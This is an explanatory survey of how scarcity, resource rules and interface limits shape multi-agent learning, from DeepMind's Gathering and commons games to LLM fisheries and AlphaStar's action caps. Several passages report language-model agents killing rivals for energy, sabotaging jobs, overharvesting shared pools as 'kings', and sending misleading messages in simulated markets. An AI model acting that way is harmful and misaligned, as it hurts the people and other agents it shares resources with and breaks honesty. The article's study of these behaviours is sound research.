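The second game in the study, Wolfpack, shows what a payoff table leaves out. Two agents called wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is higher if both wolves are within that radius. The designers can change the radius and the size of the bonus for capturing the prey together.

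Wolves hunted together more when either setting was larger. Some pairs met first and then chased the prey together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. As in Gathering, the measure may exaggerate the change, because with a larger radius a more distant wolf counts as taking part even if neither wolf behaves differently.

Depending on the settings, the payoffs in Wolfpack formed a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken or a stag hunt. Gathering and Wolfpack differ in which behaviour is easier to learn, so agents can behave differently in them even when both payoff tables are prisoner's dilemmas. In Gathering, peaceful play is easier because an agent can collect apples without watching its rival. In Wolfpack, selfish play is easier because a wolf can hunt alone but needs to coordinate to hunt in a pair. Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less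 in Wolfpack, so greater capacity favoured the harder behaviour in both games.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from a research group at Utrecht University, expresses surprise that anyone found the difference surprising and calls it "fairly obvious" from the games themselves. However, the post reverses the results, saying that more complex strategies led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The writer is right that the effect depends on the game, but the mistake suggests that its direction is not so easy to guess.

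Scarcity only partly determines whether agents fight. A wider beam, for example, would make aiming easier and probably lead to more attacks, even with the same number of apples.

### Gathering after 2017

Later researchers have mostly used Gathering to test learning methods, not to repeat the experiment on scarcity. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), for example, fixes the apples' return time at 40 frames. The rules also differ between versions of the game. In the "Gathering" used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples regrow faster when more remain nearby, which gives agents a reason to leave some uneaten.

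*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used the game with ten agents and a return time of 25 frames. All ten agents ran the same program instead of a trained neural network. Language models wrote the program and then revised it based on its results. Some programs contained elaborate combat routines, while others divided the map into territories and had agents that never attacked. The programs had to raise the average score of all ten agents, so taking apples from one agent for another could not help. Even at the same level of scarcity, then, an attack that benefits a selfish agent may waste time for a group.

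Repeating the original experiment should be much faster now. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a set of social dilemma games to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster than with an earlier suite, Melting Pot. Its nine environments do not include Gathering or Wolfpack, but the paper gives a version of the inequalities for any number of players. This version compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes, so it could describe a Gathering match with ten agents as well as one with two.

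*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) comes closest to an independent test, using a different game called Survivor. Agents earn 5 points for eating food and lose 0.1 for attacking another agent. With 225 agents on the map, they learned to gather food and did not kill each other. With 630, those near the food rushed to eat it, and those further away began killing other agents. The agents further away had no food in sight, so they gave up little by fighting, much like the agents that wait for apples in Gathering.

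This supports the link between scarcity and aggression, but having nearly three times as many agents leaves less food for each and also puts more agents within range of an attack. Crowding alone could account for some of the violence. In a similar game in *MAgent* (2017), trained agents rushed for the food first and tried to kill each other when they came close.

### Scarcity and language models

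Since 2025, several groups have placed agents built on large language models in games with limited resources. Most of these experiments don't train the model on the game, but give it the rules in a written prompt. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), for instance, the prompt for an apple-harvesting game explains how the beam works, when apples grow back, and that only the agent's own points count. Agents in Gathering had to learn by trial and error how the beam could help them. A prompted model can respond to scarcity in its first turn by drawing on what it learned about shortages and fights from its training text. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what an agent would learn from the game itself.

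*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) tests scarcity in a small economy of five language models. Each model spends energy on every piece of text it generates, and larger models spend more. It earns energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, which are worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on their difficulty. Agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some. In one version, the prompt tells agents to maximise their own energy, and in the other, it tells them to maximise the energy of the whole group.

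The researchers then cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round and expected the agents to struggle. The results were mixed:

- In the competitive version, the three smaller models still survived all 30 rounds of every run.
- In the cooperative version, two of the smaller models became more efficient. One went from earning 0.91 units for every unit it spent to 1.27, and the other from 0.86 to 1.28.
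- The two larger models ran out of energy in every run, as they had before. Together they were active for fewer rounds on average, though in the competitive version one of them lasted slightly longer, 7.2 rounds instead of 5.2.
- Agents chose the same job more often. These clashes rose from 12.8 to 17.2 a run under competition and from 8.6 to 10.0 under cooperation.

Hansen and colleagues tentatively suggest that a shorter list of jobs made choosing easier. Reasoning uses up an agent's energy, and agents with the shorter list used less of it deciding what to do. But each setting had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

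The jobs may also not have been very scarce. Each of the five agents can attempt one job a round, so six jobs are still enough for everyone. Only the best-paid work became scarce, since the number of hard jobs fell from four to two. In terms of the apple example, the cut reduced the supply but may have left it close to what the agents could use.

A separate experiment let agents spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one model did this, four times in total, and only in the competitive version. This doesn't contradict the findings from Gathering. Sabotage uses up the agent's turn and destroys the reward instead of leaving it for the saboteur, so an agent trying to gain energy for itself has little reason to choose it. Sabotage was also available only with the full 12 jobs. Nobody has tested whether these agents would attack each other if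 jobs were scarce and an attack left more for the attacker.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a more careful way to set the level of scarcity. Four agents each need 12.5 units of power to last through the simulation, and they can draw more from a shared battery. In the harshest condition, they start with 10 units each, and the battery holds enough for all four to survive if each takes exactly 2.5. In the other two conditions, they start with 15 or 30 units, enough to survive without the battery. An agent whose only goal is survival has no reason to behave differently with 15 units than with 30, so any difference between those two conditions would have to come from something other than the need to survive.

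In other experiments, agents have attacked each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents next to each other with little energy and no food. Each agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

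When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7%, although the energy and the rules were the same. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per prompt, but a fall from five attacks to one is still large. A rate that depends this much on wording is hard to attribute to scarcity alone. Language models may also attack for reasons other than need. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents can take energy from their neighbours, one agent was doing so by the third step and said it was "observing results".

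Scarcity can also make agents less helpful without making them hostile. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) limited the number of turns an agent had to finish its own task while another agent could use its help. The rate of favours was 86% with 15 turns, 43% with 8, and zero with 4, though agents still completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers kept the limit at 4 turns but told the agents to help when possible, the rate rose to 87%. The agents had therefore been able to help under the 4-turn limit, and the limit had changed what they chose to do.

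The evidence that scarcity affects honesty is weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents low on stock in a simulated market had 1.58 times the odds of sending a message that an AI judge classed as misaligned, such as one that misstated the facts. When three judges assessed the messages, the figure fell to 1.10, which is compatible with no effect. The researchers also did not set the stock levels. An agent might run low because it trades carelessly, and a careless agent may also send more false messages.

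Some language-model agents learn during an experiment. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven small models repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource that had room for one to six of them. They knew neither its capacity nor how many other agents there were. When room was scarce, reinforcement learning and mixing different models both made overloads more common, but forming groups reduced the risk. Whether the more sophisticated populations did better or worse depended on the ratio of capacity to population, which a designer can calculate before running any agents.

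## Setting how a shared resource regrows and who can guard it

In Gathering, an apple regrows after a fixed time whatever the agents do, so they can fight over the supply but never destroy it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which twelve agents roam a large map and each collects apples for itself. In this game, the chance that an apple regrows on an empty spot depends on how many apples the agents have left within two squares of it.

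| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The average wait for an apple to regrow is one divided by its chance of regrowing per step, as long as the number of apples nearby stays the same. If agents eat every apple in an area, none grow there again until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

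Economists call a supply like this a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep anyone away from it, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Users who each follow their own interest may ruin it, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons.

### Why restraint pays one agent but not twelve

Suppose a patch has room for ten apples, all close enough to count as neighbours. If $n$ apples remain and each empty spot regrows with the probability $p(n)$ from the table, the patch produces $(10-n)\,p(n)$ new apples per step on average. That is 0.08 with two apples left and 0.5, the maximum, with five. A sensible owner would therefore leave five apples in place and eat only the new ones.

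Suppose an agent finds the patch with five apples on it. It can eat all five and end the patch, which is worth about 4.9 apples after discounting, or it can leave them and eat only what regrows. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, so regrowth of half an apple a step is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ apples to an agent that has the patch to itself. If twelve agents share the regrowth equally, each share is worth only about 4.2 apples, so eating the five is better for the agent even if the other eleven hold back. If one of the others eats them first, the agent that waited loses its share of the regrowth too.

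The experiments fit this reasoning. A single agent on a small map learned a near-optimal policy and kept its apples growing, but twelve agents on the large map did not.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The twelve agents learned the same way as those in Gathering and had a similar beam, but here a single hit removed a rival for 25 steps. Training went through three phases.

At first, the agents moved at random and ate the apples they came across. Plenty of apples remained, and the group's harvest was close to the highest it would reach. The agents gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples and stopped firing the beam because it brought them no benefit.

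From about episode 900, the agents harvested well enough to strip the map. In a typical episode from this phase, no apples remained after about 500 steps and none could grow back. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. Each agent's improvements would have helped it if the others had not changed, but all twelve improved together and the apples had no time to recover.

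The harvest began to rise again around episode 1,500. With so few apples left, agents learned that removing a rival let them take the apples it would have eaten. They later removed rivals when apples were less scarce, too. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

The fighting helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time. Each hit removes an agent for 25 of the 1,000 steps, so 120 hits in an episode would keep an average of three of the twelve agents away. The agents didn't need to learn to conserve the apples, which recovered as a side effect of agents firing to get apples for themselves.

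Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam. These agents often ate everything before the episode ended, and their harvesting was considerably less sustainable at the end of training. This is good evidence that the recovery depended on removals, but the beam both reduces the number of harvesters and lets an agent guard an area. Removing agents at random, at the same rate, would help separate the two effects.

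### Four measures of how a group is doing

To follow these changes, Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. For a single episode with $N$ agents and $T$ steps, where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward, they are:

- **Efficiency**, $U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i$, the number of apples that the group collects per step.
- **Equality**, $E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 if one of twelve takes everything.
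- **Sustainability**, $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i$, where $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ collects its apples. Steady harvesting through the whole episode gives about 500. If the apples run out halfway, the figure is about 250.
- **Peace**, $P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i b_i$, where $b_i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends out of the game. This is the average number of agents in play: twelve if nobody gets hit, and nine in the example with 120 hits.

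Reward fell and then recovered during training, and a designer who looked only at reward might have blamed an unstable learning algorithm. Late in training, the agents earned about as much as they had when moving at random, but by then they were constantly shooting at one another. This difference is visible in the peace measure, which rose at first, as the agents stopped firing at random, and fell steadily once they learned to fight. The drop in sustainability was an early warning sign, because it had already begun in the first phase, while the harvest was still high.

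### One agent with a beam, and maps with walls

An agent that can keep the others out of a patch benefits from restraint, as a lone owner does. To test this, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory, where it generally kept the apples growing. It moved over a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. The other eleven usually stripped the rest of the map.

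In another experiment, all twelve agents could fire, but walls divided some maps into regions. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples and differed only in whether each region had one entrance, three entrances or no walls. Rewards were more unequal on maps where agents could exclude one another more easily. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the reward for a long time.

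To check whether the same agent stayed ahead or a different one got lucky in each episode, Perolat and colleagues picked the most successful agent from the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. Its lead eventually faded on the map with one entrance per region, and it never had a lasting lead on the maps with three entrances or no walls. On a fourth map, which also had one entrance per region, the apples in one corner were closer together and so regrew faster. The other agents never caught up there, so inequality became permanent when a region was both easy to guard and richer than the rest.

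The beam's length probably matters too, because a longer beam makes an entrance easier to guard. Perolat and colleagues give the length as 10 squares in their main results and 20 in their appendix, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

Later versions of the game build these choices into the map. In Commons Harvest Closed, described in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the apples are in rooms that an agent can defend. In one version from the suite by Guo and colleagues, two agents have to defend a patch together, so each must rely on the other not to overharvest.

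### Why every agent ends up firing

Leibo and colleagues used a table of four payoffs to describe the choice facing two players in Gathering. For a larger group, Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average reward from each of two policies against the number of players choosing it. In their diagram, players used the beam under one policy but not the other.

After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that fired the beam earned more than agents that did not, no matter how many others fired. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for everyone to fire. But the group earned the most when seven agents never fired. That arrangement wouldn't last, because any of the seven could earn more by firing.

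The incentives had been different earlier in training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that gave up firing reduced everyone else's reward, probably because fewer agents were removed, so more were eating apples. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had given up firing, each additional one that did so helped the agents that still fired and hurt those that didn't. This was probably because the remaining shooters had one fewer opponent threatening their territories, while the peaceful agents had more competition for the unguarded apples.

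The equilibrium applies only when agents choose between these two existing policies. An agent might do better with a policy that neither group used, such as firing only at agents that harvest everything in a patch.

### How much this says about people

The commons game resembles laboratory experiments in which people collect resources on a screen for money. Perolat and colleagues offer it as a model of how real communities manage fisheries or pastures. Communities often avoid ruining such resources, although simple game theory predicts that selfish users will ruin them. The agents recovered from collapse even though they could not negotiate or appeal to an authority, so trial and error can sometimes be enough.

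The experiment shows that agents can learn to manage a shared resource, but it is weak evidence about how people do it. The agents' harvest declined for roughly 600 episodes before it began to improve, and the apples were restored after each episode. A fishing community can't exhaust its waters hundreds of times to learn how to manage them. People in similar laboratory experiments could pay a fee to fine someone, whereas the agents could only remove a rival by force.

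The findings on territory have better support. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have set up territories both in real fisheries and in a laboratory game much like this one. It also makes economic sense for people to look after a resource they can keep to themselves. But people may agree on their borders by talking, so the agents may have reached a similar outcome in a different way.

Researchers still use learning agents to study human history. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), for example, gives agents actions such as harvesting and protecting to investigate how domestication might have begun. One difficulty with such models is that an agent can reach a familiar human outcome by a very different route than people did.

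### Language models share a fishery

Language models can negotiate, unlike the agents in the commons game. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether negotiating helps them preserve a shared resource. In its fishery, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

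Piatti and colleagues adapted some of the measures from the commons game and added the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts 12 months. They tested 15 models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. With most of the models, the resource never lasted 12 months. The stronger models overused the resource by 22% more without discussion than with it.

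Survival increased by four months on average when agents were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. Piatti and colleagues relate this to the moral principle "What if everybody does that?" However, the reminder also stated the largest sustainable catch, so it may have helped mainly because agents didn't have to calculate that limit themselves.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are old. A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, also showed how much the wording matters. They turned the fishery into a shared house where agents had to remove trash, a version they describe as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models tested in both versions, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the trash version. Each model had only three runs of the fishery,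 but the gap is large. The agents also discussed taking turns removing the trash, which they never did with the fishing, perhaps because people often rotate household chores.

A group can't rely on restraint to preserve the lake if nobody can guard it. Suppose four agents take 10 tons a month and a fifth takes 20. After regrowth, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. *Social Priors* (2026) tested something similar by replacing one of five agents with a version given antisocial training. None of the 15 groups reached month 12, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. Five of the original agents together had lasted all 12 months.

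Agents can also learn to manage this fishery by trial and error. In *Kant-Q* (2026), five Q-learning agents learned to take 10 tons each, and the fish stock lasted the full year. But their learning method is designed to find a Kantian equilibrium, in which no agent would want everyone to change their catch in the same way. The method therefore builds in much of the restraint that selfish agents would have to learn.

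### Changing the fishery's rules

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) varied both the growth rate of a shared resource and the strength of punishment. Stronger punishment generally made the resource last longer when growth was moderate.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) extends GovSim. In its version, the remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, and eight agents try to make it last six rounds. With GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, no group survived without a leader, while the survival rate was 53% with a fixed leader and 63% with elected ones.

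The elections may have helped less than this suggests. The candidates were prompted to have characters ranging from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. Groups with a fixed leader whose prompt favoured the common good survived in 90% of runs, and groups with a fixed competitive leader never survived, so the leader's character seems to matter more than the vote. Elected groups also shared the catch less equally than groups with a fixed leader.

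*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varies how much power one agent has over a shared resource. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point, while leaving it in the pool earns every agent 0.75 points. Among equals, each agent can take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Borah tested 11 models, and the table gives the survival rates of six of them over five runs each.

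| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The boss and the king differ only in their limits, so GPT-5's drop from 100% to zero is probably due to the missing cap. Unlike the kings, the one agent with a beam in the commons game looked after its territory. A king has much less reason to save, because it can't keep anyone out and whatever it leaves in the pool is available to the other three before its next turn. The agent with the beam had also had thousands of episodes to learn that saving was worthwhile.

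Borah took these roles from a 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker with 280 people, in which unequal power also damaged cooperation. But the groups played only once, so their results are hard to compare with those of language models that played up to 12 rounds.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents a way to exclude one another. Five agents fish for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round to avoid starving eventually. They can propose laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote, including laws that exile a member. Rehm ran eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on three lakes:

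- The first lake can supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 that the group needs. Groups got through all 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.211).
- The second shrinks until it supplies 32.5 units, and its early surplus only just makes up the difference. Groups succeeded in 5% of runs, with or without laws.
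- The third shrinks until it supplies 28 units, enough for only four agents. No group succeeded without laws, and 2.5% succeeded with them.

On the third lake, exiling one member early would match the group's needs to the supply, much as the beam did in the commons game. The agents often proposed such laws, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named who would be exiled. In a controlled test with one law, 8.3% of votes were in favour when the law removed a named agent immediately, compared with 54.7% when the removal came later and the ballot named nobody.

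Rehm also gave the group a reserve of 100 units, enough to cover the third lake's shortfall of 7 units a round for the whole game. The success rate rose to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents were still in the group at the end. Letting the agents reason for longer raised the rate by the same amount, but in all eleven successful runs the group had removed at least one member.

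## Limiting what agents can see and how fast they can act

An interface limit caps what an agent can see or how fast it can act without changing the rules of the game, such as how quickly apples regrow or how much a king may take. These limits matter most in real-time games, because a program can give a separate order to every soldier in an army while a person is still moving the mouse.

The best-documented case is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in battle "micro". A player with superhuman micro can win even if their macro is mediocre.

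### How speed can replace strategy

Lanchester's square law, a standard simple model of combat at a distance, shows how much good control can make up for. If one army has $A$ units that each destroy enemies at rate $a$, and the other has $B$ units with rate $b$, the first army wins a fight to the finish when

$$aA^2 > bB^2.$$

Suppose an agent runs its economy badly and enters a battle with 16 units against 20. If an army's strength grows with the square of its size, the agent loses when both sides control their units equally well, because 16² is 256 and 20² is 400. If precise control makes each of its units 1.7 times as effective, its strength rises to 435 and it wins. An agent rewarded only for winning would gain nothing here from a better economy, so it has no reason to learn to run one.

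Self-play complicates this argument because the agent's opponent is a copy that is just as fast. Neither side gains an advantage from speed, so the economy matters again. But the agents then learn a version of StarCraft in which every player has superb control. The units that benefit most from that control become the best ones to build, and practising with them may bring wins sooner than planning does. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that the game's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game.

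Speed is only one of the abilities that a designer can cap, and a cap on one leaves the others free.

| What the designer caps | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Average action rate | Save its actions for a battle and spend them in a burst |
| Peak action rate | Avoid wasted actions and never misclick |
| Reaction delay | Give many exact orders as soon as the delay is over |
| Precision | Follow events across the whole map at once |
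| Field of view | Act faster than any person on whatever is in view |

### Ten wins and one loss

In December 2018, AlphaStar played two professionals in private. It beat TLO 5–0, though he was not playing his specialist race (one of the game's three factions). After another week of training, it beat MaNa, one of the strongest players of the Protoss race, by the same score. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019.

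According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the system averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for the player MaNa and 678 for the player TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the game. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

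The agents had a loose cap on bursts of actions. They could take up to 50 actions in any five seconds, 100 in 15 seconds and 300 in a minute, so an agent could take 50 actions in a single second and then wait for four.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recorded games to see what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and over its fastest five seconds it peaked at a rate of 495 to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when he was flicking between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when it was moving units separately and picking out the weakest enemies.

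Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals, who often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute over five seconds outside combat. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 450 once he discounted repeated clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds reached nearly 500 or more in every game that it won against MaNa, and its commands were perfectly accurate. Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged by eye which moments counted as combat, so the exact ranges are uncertain, but the gap still makes DeepMind's original conclusion hard to defend. Speed probably contributed substantially to the wins, though we can't tell from these games whether AlphaStar would have lost without it.

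Boing Boing reported one explanation for the loose cap from a critic, Pietikäinen. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, so it picked up the human habit of pointless repeated clicking. He suspected that DeepMind had wanted a tighter cap but could not impose one, because the agent would have used up its allowance on useless clicks. With a looser cap, it could learn to use the spare actions in battle. He had no inside knowledge, but the mechanism is plausible. A cap based on human totals can be too loose because people waste many of their actions, and an agent that learns not to waste them takes far more useful actions than a person at the same rate.

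AlphaStar also saw more than its opponents. A person sees one screen of the map in detail, plus a small overview, and has to move a camera to look elsewhere. AlphaStar received a list of every unit its own side could see anywhere on the map. DeepMind dropped the camera mainly to save computation, because camera moves make a game two or three times longer for the agent to process.

Irpan (2019) describes how this view affected one game. MaNa built Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that can do great damage before the other player notices them. As soon as they came within range of its units, AlphaStar started building Observers, which detect them. A human player would probably have reacted more slowly, so the strategy was worth much less against AlphaStar than against a person. Irpan adds that exact data on every unit probably also made it easier for AlphaStar to avoid wasting shots on enemies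 that were about to die.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar in effect had a focus of attention, since it switched between places on the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. DeepMind also trained a second version that had to move a camera. On DeepMind's internal ratings, this version was almost as strong as one with the full view. MaNa beat the camera version in a live match on the day of the announcement.

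Accounts of the game suggest that the camera was only part of the reason AlphaStar lost. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news report, credits MaNa's careful scouting and his large force of Immortals, which overpowered AlphaStar's army of mostly Stalkers. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points to a blunder by AlphaStar. MaNa kept threatening its base with a flying transport, and the agent chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, instead of building one Phoenix, which can.

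That mistake looks more like poor judgement than poor visibility. But Korzekwa noticed that this version was less willing to split its army and coped less well with events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect of an agent that can't watch both at once. It had also trained for only seven days. The agents that beat MaNa had trained for twice as long, and in DeepMind's league they had won 94% of their games against the agents that played TLO, which had trained for about as long as the camera version. One game isn't enough to separate the effect of the camera from the effect of shorter training.

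### The tighter limits of October 2019

For the version it described in *Nature*, DeepMind changed several limits together, in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. Vinyals and colleagues report a cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Repeated clicks don't count, so an agent that has learned to click pointlessly doesn't use up its allowance. The agent also had to move a camera, and it couldn't see some details of enemy units outside the camera's view.

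AlphaStar's camera worked slightly differently from a human player's. AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map, and it could target places outside the view more accurately than a person can, but places inside the view less accurately.

AlphaStar's reactions had two sources of delay. It chose in advance when to look at the game next, after 370 milliseconds on average, so it could be late to notice a surprise. Processing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds, but only in live matches. These added delays may have made the matches fairer, but they couldn't have influenced the strategies AlphaStar learned because it never trained with them.

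This version played anonymously on the game's public ranking system and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players. The table compares its effective actions per minute, as counted by the game, with those of human players.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
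| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

In January, AlphaStar acted more slowly than its opponents on average but faster in bursts during battle, whereas the later version had a slightly higher average than its opponents and lower peaks. Its peaks exceed 264 actions per minute because the game counts actions differently from the cap, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that converting between the two counts is difficult.

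The human maximums make the new limits look stricter than they are. A Zerg player can order a whole batch of new units by holding down one key, and Korzekwa calculates that an adjusted keyboard can produce 6,000 actions a minute this way, but no one makes even 4,166 precise actions a minute in battle. His figures for combat are a better comparison. Professionals usually reached 200 to 350 actions a minute, so the revised limit of 264 was roughly human by this measure. He also looked at some of the public games and found peaks of up to 380, none of them in combat.

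TLO, who had joined the project and co-wrote the paper, said that the new version no longer felt superhuman and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. He had a stake in the project, but the lapses he described are consistent with the camera's expected effect of dividing the agent's attention.

### What happened when DeepMind varied the limits

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps and rated them against a fixed group of opponents. They used the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player.

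| Action limit, compared with the standard cap | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the cap to about 11 actions every five seconds barely weakened the agent, so that rate was fast enough for nearly everything it had learned to do. Cutting the cap to a tenth of its original value made the agent much weaker. Surprisingly, removing the cap also made it worse, by 148 points. By the paper's formula, the stronger player wins roughly 60% of games at that gap.

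Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have spent their training refining their control of units instead of learning a range of strategies. If so, this would directly support the idea that speed displaces strategy, but they offer it only as a possibility, and the ratings measure how strong the agents were, not how they played. Testing it would require comparing what the agents built and how they responded to unfamiliar openings.

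The experiment was also small, using only one map and one race. Training was much shorter than for the final system, so the unlimited agents might have caught up later. All the agents started by imitating people and were penalized for departing from human play. An agent that learned from scratch with no cap might rely on speed far more.

The paper tests the camera's effect by comparing agents that had only imitated human games. The agent with a camera beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent in 87% of games, and the agent without one won 96%. In January, DeepMind had found only a small gap between agents with and without a camera after reinforcement learning, so further training may teach agents to manage the camera better. Neither comparison shows whether the camera changed which strategies the agents chose.

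### Reaction time in Dota 2

Before the Benchmark match in August 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no evidence that the system's play had changed. The company explained that the system's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

The explanation is reasonable, but OpenAI published no comparison of agents with and without the longer delay. In self-play, both teams slow down together, so a change in how much reflexes matter would be easy to miss. The longer delay also did not remove the system's other advantages. At every step, the system received about 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, while a person has to click on units one at a time to get the same information. Each of the five networks received nearly the same information at the same moment, so they could coordinate without exchanging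 messages.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collected reactions to this arrangement. The researcher Mike Cook liked the project overall but pointed out that even with a 200-millisecond delay, the agents interrupted spells and combined their abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. Motherboard called the interface "basically cheating" and noted that tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

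Berner and colleagues defend the interface by saying that they wanted to study planning, not vision, and that drawing every frame as an image would have multiplied the computation needed for training many times over. They don't believe the differences biased the matches much, but they concede that the 250 milliseconds they cite for human reactions comes from controlled experiments and is probably too low for a real game. People in such experiments wait for one signal and press one button, whereas a Dota 2 player has to notice the spell among everything else on the screen, decide how to respond and aim. An agent that does all of this in 200 milliseconds every time has a large advantage, even though its delay is close to the laboratory figure for humans.

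### Three views of a fair match

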